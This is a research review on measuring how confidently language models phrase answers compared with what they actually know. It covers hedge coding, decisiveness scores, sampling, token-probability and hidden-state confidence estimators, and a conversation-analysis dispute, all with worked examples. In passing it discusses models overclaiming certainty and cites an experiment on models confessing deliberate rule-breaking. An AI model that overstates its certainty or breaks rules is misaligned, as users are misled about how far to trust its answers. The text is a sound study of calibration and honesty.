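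*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.75 for a related task. A person and GPT-4 each read 100 explanations of political claims and decided whether each explanation called the claim true, called it false or did neither. They agreed on 86.7 per cent, which, given the kappa, implies that about 47 per cent agreement was expected by chance. This kappa measures agreement about which side an explanation takes, not how strongly it takes it.

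Ghafouri and colleagues instead used correlations to measure agreement about strength. Fourteen coders rated the assertiveness of texts from 0 to 10, and the researchers correlated each coder's ratings with the average. The correlations ranged from 0.495 to 0.813 and centred on about 0.7. A correlation shows whether coders put the texts in a similar order, but not whether they gave them similar scores. A coder who rated every text two points higher than everybody else did could still have a perfect correlation. This is a serious problem if researchers want to subtract a measure of knowledge from the score, because the two extra points would look like overclaiming.

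### Checking for hedges

The simplest automated method records only whether an assertion has a hedge. Yona and colleagues criticise an earlier system of this kind for putting "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" in the same category.

Programs can find hedges reliably. Liu and Cohan had a language model extract the marker from each sentence and compared its output with their own annotations of 300 samples. Of the markers the model reported, 97 per cent were real (precision 0.97), and it missed none (recall 1.0). Their instruction to use no more than one marker per sentence probably made the task easier. They also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, which makes sense because readers draw conclusions from plain statements too.

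Word lists can also miss positions expressed without a listed phrase. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) tested eight models with 104 questions. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "in my view", and separately had two language models decide whether each sentence reported facts and other people's views or expressed the speaker's own position. When the question was neutral, most of the models used almost no first-person phrases, yet 27 to 48 per cent of their classified sentences expressed a position. A word list would have missed nearly all of these sentences.

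The sentence labels are uncertain because Liu and Ren had no human labels to compare them with and did not record how often the two judges disagreed. They counted a sentence only when both judges gave it the same label, so the result excludes the sentences that were hardest to classify.

### Decisiveness as a reader's probability

Yona and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no coding with a number. They define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability that a reader would give it of being true, judging only from the response. In symbols, for an assertion A in a response R to a question Q:

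decisiveness(A) = Pr(A is true | R, Q)

A decisiveness score like this runs from 0 to 1, as confidence does, so one can subtract a model's confidence from it. This isn't possible with the seven named levels because they only give an order, and the distance between "somewhat certain" and "highly certain" is undefined.

The researchers obtain the score by giving a language model the question, the answer and some worked examples. In these examples, an answer that begins "I think" and names one episode of a television series scores 0.8. An answer that gives "either the first or second episode" is split into two assertions that score 0.5 each, even though it has no words expressing doubt.

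An answer that avoids the question contains no assertion to score, so the scoring prompt gives it a placeholder of 1.0. Yona and colleagues left these answers out because including them would make refusals look like the most decisive answers. The exclusion mattered because models avoided about 1 per cent of questions under the ordinary prompt but 10 per cent when told to express uncertainty.

To validate the judge, they rewrote 100 model answers so that each included a hedge such as "Highly likely". They then compared the judge's average score for each hedge with the probabilities people had given the same phrase in an existing survey. The two generally agreed, though the paper shows this in a chart and gives no correlation. The 0.97 correlation it reports is for a different score, which measures the model's confidence. The survey also covered only the phrases, so it doesn't show that the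 judge scores a whole answer, with its evidence, attributions and presuppositions, as people would.

*MetaFaith* (2025) uses one prompt to extract assertions and another to score them, and compares the scores with human annotations. Separate prompts make errors easier to trace, because researchers can see whether a claim such as "the injury is a sprain" was scored too low or never extracted.

The definition also leaves some room to confuse how certain a statement sounds with how likely it is to be true. A reader who thinks "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1920" is probably false might answer 0.1 when asked how likely it is to be true, but would answer close to 1 when asked how certain the writer sounds. Only the second question measures stance, so a scoring prompt should ask about the writer's apparent certainty.

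### Models trained on assertiveness ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues trained models to predict people's ratings directly. Their 800 texts came in equal numbers from five sources: persuasive arguments by people and models, newspaper comments, Reddit debates, a model's explanations of political claims, and writing about science. The coders' instructions described an assertive statement as one that uses "clear, decisive language and conveys a high level of confidence".

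The researchers compared several systems by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and human scores. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o did best in the original comparison, with less than half the error of earlier methods. The researchers also trained it on four sources and tested it on the fifth, to see whether it worked on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its average error in this test was 1.08, and a later model, a fine-tuned Llama with 11 billion parameters, reduced this to 0.87. These errors are standardised, so they are useful for ranking systems but don't convert directly into points on the coders' scale.

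An older system, trained by other researchers on scientific writing, had an error of 0.83 on texts from its own training source but between 1.56 and 2.31 on texts from the other four sources. An assertiveness model that works well on scientific findings can therefore fail on ordinary argument. Anyone who wants to score medical answers should first collect human ratings of some of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues then compared the GPT-4o scores with ratings from 467 Americans. They took GPT-4's explanations of why political claims were true or false and had another model write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each. Each participant rated four explanations. The GPT-4o scores and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.593 across all the texts. The correlation was 0.372 within the more assertive versions, 0.400 within the originals, and only 0.048 within the less assertive versions.

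A correlation of 0.048 means the system could hardly rank the hesitant texts at all, though some drop is unsurprising because correlations usually fall when the texts are similar. The system could tell a hesitant explanation from a forceful one, which simply counting hedges might also do. The reason for having a graded score is to distinguish "I'm almost sure" from "I have no idea", and this test gives little evidence that the system can do that.

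The system also differs from decisiveness in giving one score to a whole text. The answer about the ankle would get a single number, although it hedges a claim about a fracture and presupposes a diagnosis. A text can also be assertive about ignorance, as in "Nobody can possibly know whether this is true," which is forceful but doesn't claim that the statement is true or false.

### What a model's activations suggest about assertiveness

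Assertiveness may include more than certainty. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) looked for evidence of this inside a small Llama model with one billion parameters. They trained it on 645 of the texts that Ghafouri and colleagues collected, then recorded its activations, the numbers that each of its 16 layers computes while processing a text.

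The activations for assertive and unassertive texts differed most in layers 5 and 6. Within the most assertive texts, the researchers found two clusters, which they labelled "emotional" and "logical" with help from ChatGPT summaries. They then removed the activation pattern associated with each cluster and measured how much worse the model became at predicting human ratings. Removing the emotional pattern made its predictions worse for most kinds of text, while removing the logical pattern mainly affected the assertive texts in the logical cluster.

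Expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical cluster but had little influence on the predictions. If larger systems work the same way, a high assertiveness score could reflect an angry or passionate tone as much as a claim to know. An indignant newspaper comment might then score higher than an encyclopedia entry that states its facts without emphasis.

This is limited evidence, because only 25 of the texts were in the high-assertiveness group. The model was also rating other people's writing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model when it answers a question with "It's 1879" rather than "I think it was 1879".

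### Hedges in seven languages

Most of this work uses English, and most of it gives each hedge a single number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) collected ratings in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi, and recorded a range for each expression.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions that existed in all seven languages and had GPT-5 mini write the correct answers with different degrees of confidence. They then selected 80 answers per language, covering 20 questions at four levels of confidence, for a total of 560. A typical answer was "I can say with certainty that it's b."

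Ten native speakers per language then used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer being correct. They were told to ignore whether the answer was actually correct. Every answer was correct, so differences in the ratings could not have come from differences in accuracy.

The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the raters' ranges for each expression. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and whose average is α / (α + β). For each rater, they calculated the area under the curve between that rater's two limits. They then chose the α and β that maximised the sum of the logarithms of these areas across all raters.

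A curve can show that people broadly agree about one hedge and differ about another with the same average. But if all the raters' ranges overlap, the fitting rule favours a narrow spike inside the overlap, however wide the individual ranges are. The width of a curve may therefore reflect disagreement between raters more than how vague each of them found the expression.

| Language | Raters kept | Average lowest probability | Average highest probability |
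|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| French | 10 | 37.2% | 62.5% |
| German | 10 | 36.5% | 60.8% |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2% | 68.8% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3% | 59.9% |
| Mandarin | 8 | 41.3% | 65.6% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0% | 68.0% |

Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the low-confidence expressions than speakers of most other languages did. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the high-confidence ones. The languages differed more on expressions at these two extremes than on moderate ones.

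These differences may come partly from the sentences rather than the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote separate expressions in each language and labeled which ones were low confidence, so its Italian hedges could have been stronger than its German ones. The researchers checked samples by hand in English and Italian but relied on translation back into English for the other languages. Bilingual speakers could separate the two explanations by rating matched expressions in both of their languages.

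The rule for excluding raters may also have hidden some disagreement. It removed anyone who gave a high-certainty expression a minimum below 40 per cent or a low-certainty expression a maximum above 60 per cent, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. If Hindi speakers really do assign higher probabilities to weak hedges, the rule would have removed those who did so most, and the true difference could be larger than reported.

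Even after this filtering, the raters' ranges split into separate groups for 11 per cent of the expressions overall, with rates of 25 per cent in Japanese and about 1 per cent in Mandarin. Many of the splits came from a single unusual rater, but others looked like real differences of interpretation. For a Japanese sentence meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now", some raters chose probabilities near zero and others chose low to moderate probabilities. An average would fall between the two groups and might not represent either group's interpretation.

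Terranova and colleagues also used the ratings to score new expressions automatically. Their best method finds the most similar rated expressions and averages their scores, giving more weight to the closest matches. With only 560 examples and a fairly small vocabulary of hedges, this method was more accurate than a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters. Its estimate of the average probability for unseen expressions was off by 0.075, compared with 0.183 for the fine-tuned model.

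### Grounded markers and performed hesitancy

All of these scores measure how strong a claim sounds, not whether its markers have any grounding. *Saying More Than They Know* found a doubled rate of performed hesitancy in models' texts, but that result depends on how its author, Asim Bakhshi, defined and counted the markers.

He counts four kinds of marker as genuine: modal verbs such as "might", adverbs such as "probably", phrases that limit the basis of a claim, such as "judging by the biopsy results", and evidentials such as "we measured". Performed hesitancy has two kinds: stock remarks that a subject is complicated, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers", and mentions of a condition or viewpoint that the writer never specifies, such as "From a certain perspective".

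Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each from human experts, human non-experts and language models. The human texts were written before November 2022, so their writers could not have used ChatGPT. The four models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ significantly from one another on his combined measures.

Density is measured in markers per sentence. The models' density of 0.114 for performed hesitancy is about one marker every nine sentences, and the experts' 0.057 is about one every eighteen. Individual texts varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.102 for the models and 0.051 for the experts, so many of the models' texts contained no more performed hesitancy than an expert's.

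The models' density of genuine markers was 0.242, between the experts' 0.283 and the non-experts' 0.182. Bakhshi's ratio of genuine to performed markers also places the models between the two groups, but largely because he adds 1 to the performed density before dividing. With performed densities as small as 0.057 and 0.114, adding 1 makes the divisors nearly equal. Dividing the group averages directly puts the models last, with about 2 genuine markers for each performed one, compared with about 5 for experts and 3 for non-experts.

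The instructions to the models make the comparison harder to interpret. Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers had no such instructions. He suggests that this probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, so their ordinary output would contain more of it. It is at least as plausible that the instructions increased it, since a model told to discuss uncertainty may add remarks about complexity to comply. The uncertainty instruction could also explain why 24 per cent of the models' texts ended by leaving the question open, against 2.7 per cent of the experts'. Running the same prompts without that instruction would help to test this.

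A language model also did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not fully check its labels against those of human coders. The labels need that check because performed hesitancy is hard to identify. One of his examples is "It depends on how one defines causation," but a philosopher could write that sentence as a precise objection and explain the definitions in the next paragraph.

The labels "genuine" and "performed" also imply more than a text can establish. A writer who has never seen the biopsy results can still write "judging by the biopsy results", and one who knows a subject thoroughly may call it nuanced out of habit. Coders need evidence from outside the text to tell whether writers had the basis they claim for their statements.

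## Deciding what a model knows

Researchers have to choose what counts as evidence of what a language model knows, apart from how certain it sounds. There are three main candidates. The first is the model's track record, which is the share of similar questions it answers correctly. The second is its intrinsic confidence, which is how strongly it favors a particular answer. The third is its access to the answer, which might come from a document it has retrieved, a calculation it has run, or only its training.

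### The logbook on the dashboard

The three can give very different results for the same answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, using a question from MuSR, a collection of stories that test reasoning over several steps. An aircraft's logbook belongs in the passenger cabin, but a character called Emily moves it to the cockpit dashboard. The model has to work out where Charles would look for it, and the correct answer is the passenger cabin.

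QwQ-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, chose the dashboard after three steps. The researchers had it redo each step ten times, and every new version agreed with the original, giving a confidence of 1.000. Its accuracy on MuSR was 65.3 per cent. It had access to the whole story, which was in the prompt.

The wording of the model's reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.667. This roughly matched the track record but was lower than the model's confidence, so by the second measure the model was underclaiming, even though its answer was wrong.

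A track record also depends on which questions count as similar. QwQ-32B correctly answered 86.9 per cent of the questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, but only 11.2 per cent of those from HLE, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects. The Tay Bridge question could be grouped with questions about nineteenth-century dates, Scottish history or railway accidents, and a model might do better on one group than another. Whichever group the researcher chooses, every question in it gets the same score, so a track record can't show which individual answers are unreliable.

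Access is easier to record as a category than as a number. The record should come from the system's log, not from the sources an answer mentions. Access doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the logbook example shows. A retrieved page can also be out of date, and a program can run without errors but do the wrong calculation. Still, access affects what a user can check, which neither of the other measures shows.

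### Asking the model again

When a model is asked how firmly it holds an answer, its reply is evidence of how certain it sounds, because the reply is also wording. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave their answers. On individual classification questions, the average correlation was only 0.135.

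Repeating the original question is more informative. Because the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a model can give different answers to the same question. A researcher asks it k times, each time in a new conversation, and counts how many of the replies agree with the answer A:

confidence(A) = (number of replies that agree with A) / k

If seven of ten replies date the Tay Bridge collapse to 1879, the confidence is 0.7. This method needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial services that provide nothing else. But ten replies give only a rough estimate. If the model would give 1879 in 70 per cent of a very large number of replies, the standard error with ten is about 0.14, so a result of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be surprising.

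Long reasoning is harder to compare, because two attempts may take different routes and have no matching steps. Gani and colleagues therefore kept the earlier steps fixed. For each step they tested, they gave the model the question and everything it had written up to that point, then generated ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small language model judged whether each continuation was consistent with the original step. To limit computation, they tested at most 20 steps per response, always including the first and last. Testing up to 100 steps gave almost the same averages.

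Because the earlier steps were fixed, the score of 1.000 shows only that each step was stable given the steps before it, not that the model would always choose the dashboard. Once QwQ-32B had written that the logbook was on the dashboard, its continuations were unlikely to send Charles anywhere else. Ten fresh attempts at the whole question might have varied more.

The same method can give a low score to reasoning that reaches the right answer. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, correctly chose the passenger cabin after 147 steps, but its sampling confidence was only 0.535. Gani and colleagues suggest that its many intermediate steps varied more when repeated.

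### Using token probabilities

If the model's developer or host reveals token probabilities, a researcher can estimate confidence from a single answer. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Before choosing a token, the model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. Zhang and colleagues took the logits for the permitted answers and converted them into probabilities with the softmax function:

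p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_a is the logit for the chosen answer, and the sum covers all permitted answers. If the logits for options A to D are 3, 1, 1 and 0, the probability of A is about 0.76. The calculation ignores every other token, so it can hide that the model gave most of its probability to something else, such as the beginning of a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this number as the model's true uncertainty, because it can be poorly calibrated. In larger instruction-tuned models it was often close to 1, so it did little to distinguish one answer from another.

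For longer text, Gani and colleagues used a method called DeepConf, which looks at the five most probable tokens at each position:

C = −(1/5) Σ log P(j)

The score is the average of C over the tokens in a step, divided by 8 and capped at 1. It is high when one token is far more probable than the others, because the logarithms of very small probabilities are large negative numbers.

In an invented example where the leading token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the score is 0.46. If the leading token has 0.9996 and the next four have 0.0001 each, the score rises to 0.92. Five equally likely tokens score 0.20, but ten equally likely tokens score 0.29, even though the model is less certain about the next token. The method is meant for cases where one token clearly leads, and in those cases it usually gives more certain predictions higher scores.

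A DeepConf score isn't a probability. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 96 per cent can score less than 0.5. Gani and colleagues chose to divide by 8 based on the range of scores in early experiments, and they acknowledge that this may compress differences between high scores. Subtracting a DeepConf score from decisiveness therefore compares two numbers that both run from 0 to 1 but mean different things.

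### Grouping answers by meaning

Token probabilities also depend on phrasing. "It fell in 1879" and "The year was 1879" give the same answer but split the probability, so each can have a low probability even if the model almost always gives that year. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues calculated it by sampling five answers to each question. They used a separate program to group the answers by meaning, then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group:

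p(group) = Σ (product of the token probabilities in each answer)

The entropy is the average negative logarithm of these totals, where |C| is the number of groups:

SE = −(1/|C|) Σ log p(group)

Suppose three of the five answers give 1879, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and two give 1878, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The group totals are 0.6 and 0.2, and the entropy is about 1.06. If all five answers gave 1879 and their probabilities added up to 0.9, the entropy would be about 0.11, and this lower entropy would mean higher confidence.

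This version gives every group the same weight, so one unlikely answer can raise the entropy a lot. Two groups with total probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 give an entropy of 2.33, while an even split between two answers gives 0.69, which makes the nearly certain model look less certain than the divided one. The standard definition of entropy weights each logarithm by its probability and ranks these cases the other way round.

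Semantic entropy requires repeated answers and their token probabilities. It also has no upper limit, so a researcher can't subtract it from decisiveness without converting it first. Zhang and colleagues only tested whether semantic entropy rose and fell with the models' self-reported confidence.

### Reading hidden states

Researchers who can run the model themselves can also use its hidden states, the activations that it computes for each token. A common approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states for statements already labelled true or false. A simple probe multiplies the hidden state h by a set of learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability:

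p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

A probe is trained on statements labeled true or false, so it estimates whether a statement is correct. This is closer to predicting how often the model is right about a particular kind of statement than to measuring how strongly the model favors an answer.

Gani and colleagues used a method that needs no such labels, called Recurrent Confidence Chain, or RCC. It first compares the hidden states of each step with those of the step before:

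A_i = E_(i−1) E_iᵀ / √d

E_(i−1) and E_i contain the hidden states for the two steps, and d is the length of each hidden state. After a softmax, the method keeps only the strongest links between tokens. It uses these links to select and combine the probabilities of tokens in the current step, which gives a local confidence q_i. It then blends this with the confidence carried over from earlier steps:

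p_1 = q_1, and p_i = 0.4 q_i + 0.6 p_(i−1)

If three steps have local confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their final scores are 0.90, 0.74 and 0.80. The low confidence in the second step lowers the score of the third, which is sensible if the third depends on it. RCC is only partly a reading of hidden states, because it combines token probabilities and uses the hidden states to determine which of them count.

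### Three estimates for the same reasoning

Gani and colleagues applied sampling, DeepConf and RCC to the same pieces of reasoning, on questions about mathematics, science, law and stories. In one legal example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. It correctly answered "No". Its reasoning included the words "But I'm uncertain" and had a decisiveness of 0.565.

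| Estimator | Confidence in the legal example | Correlation with decisiveness, step by step | Examples in which decisiveness exceeded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.445 | 31.2% |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.210 | 26.9% |
| Sampling | 0.880 | 0.163 | 44.7% |

All three estimators suggest that the model underclaimed in the legal example, but their estimates of the amount range from 0.11 to 0.32. The share of all examples in which the model appears to overclaim also depends on the estimator, ranging from about 27 per cent with RCC to 45 per cent with sampling.

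When the researchers compared whole pieces of reasoning instead of steps, the Spearman (rank) correlation with the wording rose to 0.631 for DeepConf and fell to 0.104 for sampling. These correlations don't measure how closely the estimators agree with one another.

DeepConf's higher correlation doesn't make it the best measure of what a model knows because, as Gani and colleagues point out, it follows the local wording of the text. A phrase such as "Wait, but maybe" sounds doubtful and could continue in many ways, which would lower the probability of each possible next token. The wording would then affect both scores, and DeepConf would make the gap between stance and status look smaller than it is.

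Which model appears more confident can depend on the estimator. On the AIME questions, RCC gave QwQ-32B an average confidence of 0.885 and DeepSeek-R1-8B 0.763, while DeepConf gave QwQ-32B 0.795 and DeepSeek-R1-8B 0.909. On HLE, QwQ-32B was right only 11.2 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was between 0.61 and 0.82, depending on the estimator.

Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single internal signal of uncertainty that their wording could express. Their results could also mean that such a signal exists but the three methods each measure it badly, on different scales. Until someone determines which is true, a finding that a model overclaims is much more convincing if it holds under more than one estimator.

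### Knowing which answers are wrong

A model's confidence scores can be right on average without helping to tell whether a particular answer is correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain this by distinguishing calibration from discrimination. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 per cent of them right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, because every answer gets the same score.

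The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(correct answer scores higher) + ½ Pr(tie)

A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. The model that always reports 0.6 gets an AUROC of 0.5, since every comparison is a tie.

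Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that AUROC usually fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one set of experiments, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Several of these models are old, and newer ones may do better.

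Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answers 25 per cent of questions incorrectly and has well-calibrated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.71. The model can reduce its errors by declining to answer when its confidence is low, but bringing the error rate down to 5 per cent would also remove 52 per cent of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28 per cent. The loss would fall below 5 per cent only with an AUROC of at least 0.95, far above any they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

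The 5 per cent appears to be a share of all the questions asked, including those the model declines, because typical score distributions with this AUROC lead to the loss of about half the correct answers only if it is measured that way. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would then keep 360 of its 750 correct answers and 50 of its 250 errors. About 12 per cent of the answers it still gave would be wrong, which is more than twice the rate the target suggests.

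Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may fundamentally lack the information needed to separate their correct answers from their errors. They point to probes that work on one kind of statement and fail on others, and to errors that models make with high confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess to deliberate rule-breaking did not confess to factual errors.

This evidence suggests a permanent limit but doesn't establish one. A probe may fail on new statements because its training examples were too narrow, even if the hidden states contain the information. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, since errors are easier to separate from correct answers when some questions are very easy and others almost impossible.

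Because of this limit, Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its intrinsic confidence. "I'm confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which it could convey without knowing whether the answer is true. This is easier to achieve than flagging every error, but it wouldn't help when a model is consistently wrong. A model that gave 1878 for the Tay Bridge every time could state that date with complete certainty and still meet this standard.

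Yona and colleagues point out that even a model with access to a search engine needs some measure of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much weight to give a retrieved page that contradicts what it learned in training.

### The dispute over status in conversation analysis

Conversation analysts have argued for a decade about a similar problem with people. Heritage's account requires speakers to keep track of who knows what, and Lindwall and colleagues ask how an analyst could establish this in a particular conversation.

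In one example from a medical interview, a doctor asks "Are you married?", the patient says no, and the doctor says "You're divorced currently." Heritage argues that the patient hears this statement as a question because she is the authority on her own marital status. Lindwall and colleagues think the order of the conversation is enough to explain it. The doctor is going through a list of questions, has just heard "no" and is offering the next most likely answer, so the patient can tell that she should confirm or correct it without comparing what she and the doctor know.

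They also dispute Heritage's reading of Shelley's protest to her friend, which assumes that Shelley knows her own history best. In a longer transcript, Shelley answers her own question about when else she had dropped her girlfriends for a man. She brings up a party she missed because of a man called Jay, admits that her friend is right about it, and later mentions a Halloween party she should have gone to. Her friend was affected by this behaviour and saw some of it, so the two are partly arguing about which of them is the authority on it.

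Lindwall and colleagues suggest that analysts often reason in the opposite direction from the one Heritage describes. These analysts recognise from the conversation that somebody is asking for information, and then conclude that this person must have known less.

In *The inference making machine meets the epistemic engine*, Lynch tested the idea by coding a call to a suicide prevention centre. The transcript comes from a 1964 lecture by Harvey Sacks, the founder of conversation analysis. A man says that he went to move his wife out of the way during a quarrel, and that her sister then called the police. The counsellor asks, "Didn't you smack her one?" When the man says no, the counsellor tells him that he isn't telling the story. The man eventually agrees that he shoved her.

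Only the man was there, so he should have the higher status. But the counsellor knew that people don't usually call the police for no reason, and correctly inferred that something was missing. When Lynch tried to label each turn K+ or K-, first for stance and then for status, he could rarely separate the two. He found the same problem in police interrogations, where an officer who says "I've already talked to everybody there" may be bluffing. He concludes that analysts tend to assign status case by case, without a consistent method.

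Heritage (2018) replies to these criticisms in *The ubiquity of epistemics*. He denies that he replaced the study of social norms with psychology, and that his work violates the "next-turn proof procedure", the practice of checking an interpretation of what one person says against how the next person responds. In a later reply, *The Epistemics of Epistemics*, Heritage (2024) accepts that analysts may attribute knowledge to speakers only when the interaction itself provides the grounds. He describes seven sources of evidence that can provide these grounds, separately or together.

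An analyst can sometimes judge a speaker's status from the talk itself. Whether someone who has been told the time replies "Oh thank you" or "That's right. Well done!" is evidence of whether they already knew it. This works less well for the police officer who may be bluffing, because the interview may contain nothing that reveals what he knew.

If the evidence for what speakers know (their status) comes entirely from how they talk, it is no longer independent of how certain they sound (their stance), which makes the gap between the two hard to measure. An analyst can still find places where a conversation contradicts itself, but a speaker who overclaims consistently and whom nobody challenges will look like one who knows.

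### Whether the objection applies to models

Part of this objection is weaker for a language model. Nobody can rerun Shelley's argument to see whether she would ask the same question, but a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, compare the replies with an answer key and, if the model is open, examine the probabilities behind each word. None of this evidence depends on how certain the original answer sounded, though DeepConf shows that an estimator based on it can still be affected by the wording.

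The researcher still has to make choices that the conversation doesn't settle. Lindwall and colleagues discuss an invented telephone call in which someone says "It's raining." A listener in the park might take this as a question if the speaker has just woken up indoors. Lindwall and colleagues ask why having just woken up should be the relevant fact, rather than, say, having watched the weather forecast. A researcher makes the same kind of choice by judging a model by its record on nineteenth-century dates rather than railway accidents, or by using RCC instead of sampling.

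Status also depends on the listener, but these estimators measure only the model. A model with a confidence of 0.8 about a rash may know far more than most users but less than a dermatologist who asks it the same question. The counsellor's inference is also a reason not to assume that users always know more than the model about their own lives. A model that has read only a description of someone's symptoms may recognise a condition that the person has never heard of.

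The objection is stronger for the right to know. Heritage defined status as the "parties' joint recognition of their comparative access, knowledgeability, and rights" in an area of knowledge. Resampling can't show whether a user recognises a model's right to make a diagnosis. One user may accept "It's ringworm" as expert advice, while another treats it as a computer program's guess. By Heritage's definition, the model could have a different status in each conversation, even with the same accuracy and confidence.

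A model could also resemble the patients Heritage describes, who have knowledge but lack the authority to voice it. For example, it might identify ringworm correctly 95 per cent of the time but have no licence and no responsibility for the patient. The certainty of a flat "It's ringworm" would then closely match the model's accuracy, but a user could still reasonably object that the model should not be giving a diagnosis.

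## Comparing the two scores

A researcher who has scored how certain an assertion sounds, and has chosen a measure of what the model knows, can subtract one number from the other:

gap(A) = decisiveness(A) − status(A)

This is the stance-status gap. A positive gap means the model overclaims, and a negative gap means it underclaims. The result can depend on the choice of status measure, as it did for QwQ-32B's reasoning about the logbook.

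### One answer with three assertions

Suppose a model writes, "The first Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879. The collapse killed 75 people. I think Thomas Bouch designed the bridge." A researcher scores the decisiveness of each assertion, then asks the model about each fact 20 more times. The new replies agree with the original year in 18 of 20 cases, the death toll in 8 and the designer in 17.

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Confidence | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
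|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge collapsed in 1879 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| The collapse killed 75 people | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Thomas Bouch designed the bridge | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.72 | +0.10 | 0.27 |

The model overclaims a lot about the death toll and underclaims about the designer. These two gaps partly cancel, so the mean signed gap is only +0.10, a slight overclaim.

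In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues avoid this cancellation by ignoring the sign. They define the faithfulness of a response with n assertions as:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|

Here that is 1 − 0.80/3, or about 0.73. This number shows that the wording and the confidence differ, but not in which direction. It would still be 0.73 if the model had underclaimed by 0.50 about the death toll and overclaimed by 0.25 about the designer.

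Averaging the positive and negative gaps separately preserves the information in both scores. The overclaims add up to 0.55, or 0.183 per assertion, and the underclaim averages 0.083 per assertion. The difference between these averages is the mean signed gap, 0.10. Their sum is 0.267, and subtracting it from 1 gives the faithfulness score.

Any average can also hide a serious error among trivial facts. If the model added seven more assertions whose wording matched its confidence exactly, faithfulness would rise to 0.92, but a reader would be just as likely to repeat the wrong death toll. Also reporting the largest overclaim in each answer therefore helps.

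Some of the measured gap is noise. With 20 replies, the standard error of the confidence is about 0.11 for the death toll and 0.07 for the year. The overclaim of 0.50 is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.05 could easily be. Faithfulness ignores the sign of each gap, so random errors don't cancel out. A model whose wording matched its confidence perfectly would still score only about 0.93 with 20 replies per question, if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

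Longer answers raise another problem because they can include details that the new replies never mention. Suppose the model adds that the night was stormy, and none of the 20 replies mentions the weather. The 2024 formula counts only contradictions, so the confidence would be 1. Liu and Cohan count a reply that neither supports nor contradicts a sentence as half a contradiction, so the confidence would be 0.5. A flat statement about the storm would match the model's confidence under the first rule but overstate it by 0.5 under the second.

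### Matches and mismatches

Sorting assertions into four groups makes the direction of a mismatch easy to see. This table uses a cut-off of 0.75 for both scores.

| | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|
| **High stance** | Match: "It collapsed in 1879" (18 of 20 replies agree) | Overclaiming: "The collapse killed 75 people" (8 of 20 agree) |
| **Low stance** | Underclaiming: "I think Thomas Bouch designed it" (17 of 20 agree) | Match: "Perhaps 75 people died, but I'm not sure" (8 of 20 agree) |

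The cut-off is arbitrary. If it were 0.5, "I think", which has a decisiveness of 0.60, would count as a high stance, and the assertion about the designer would become a match. The table is useful for reading through examples, but the numerical gaps are better for comparing models.

An assertion can be a match and still be false, as when a model gives the same wrong date every time. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes". Many of them would count as overclaims if the researcher measured status by track record instead.

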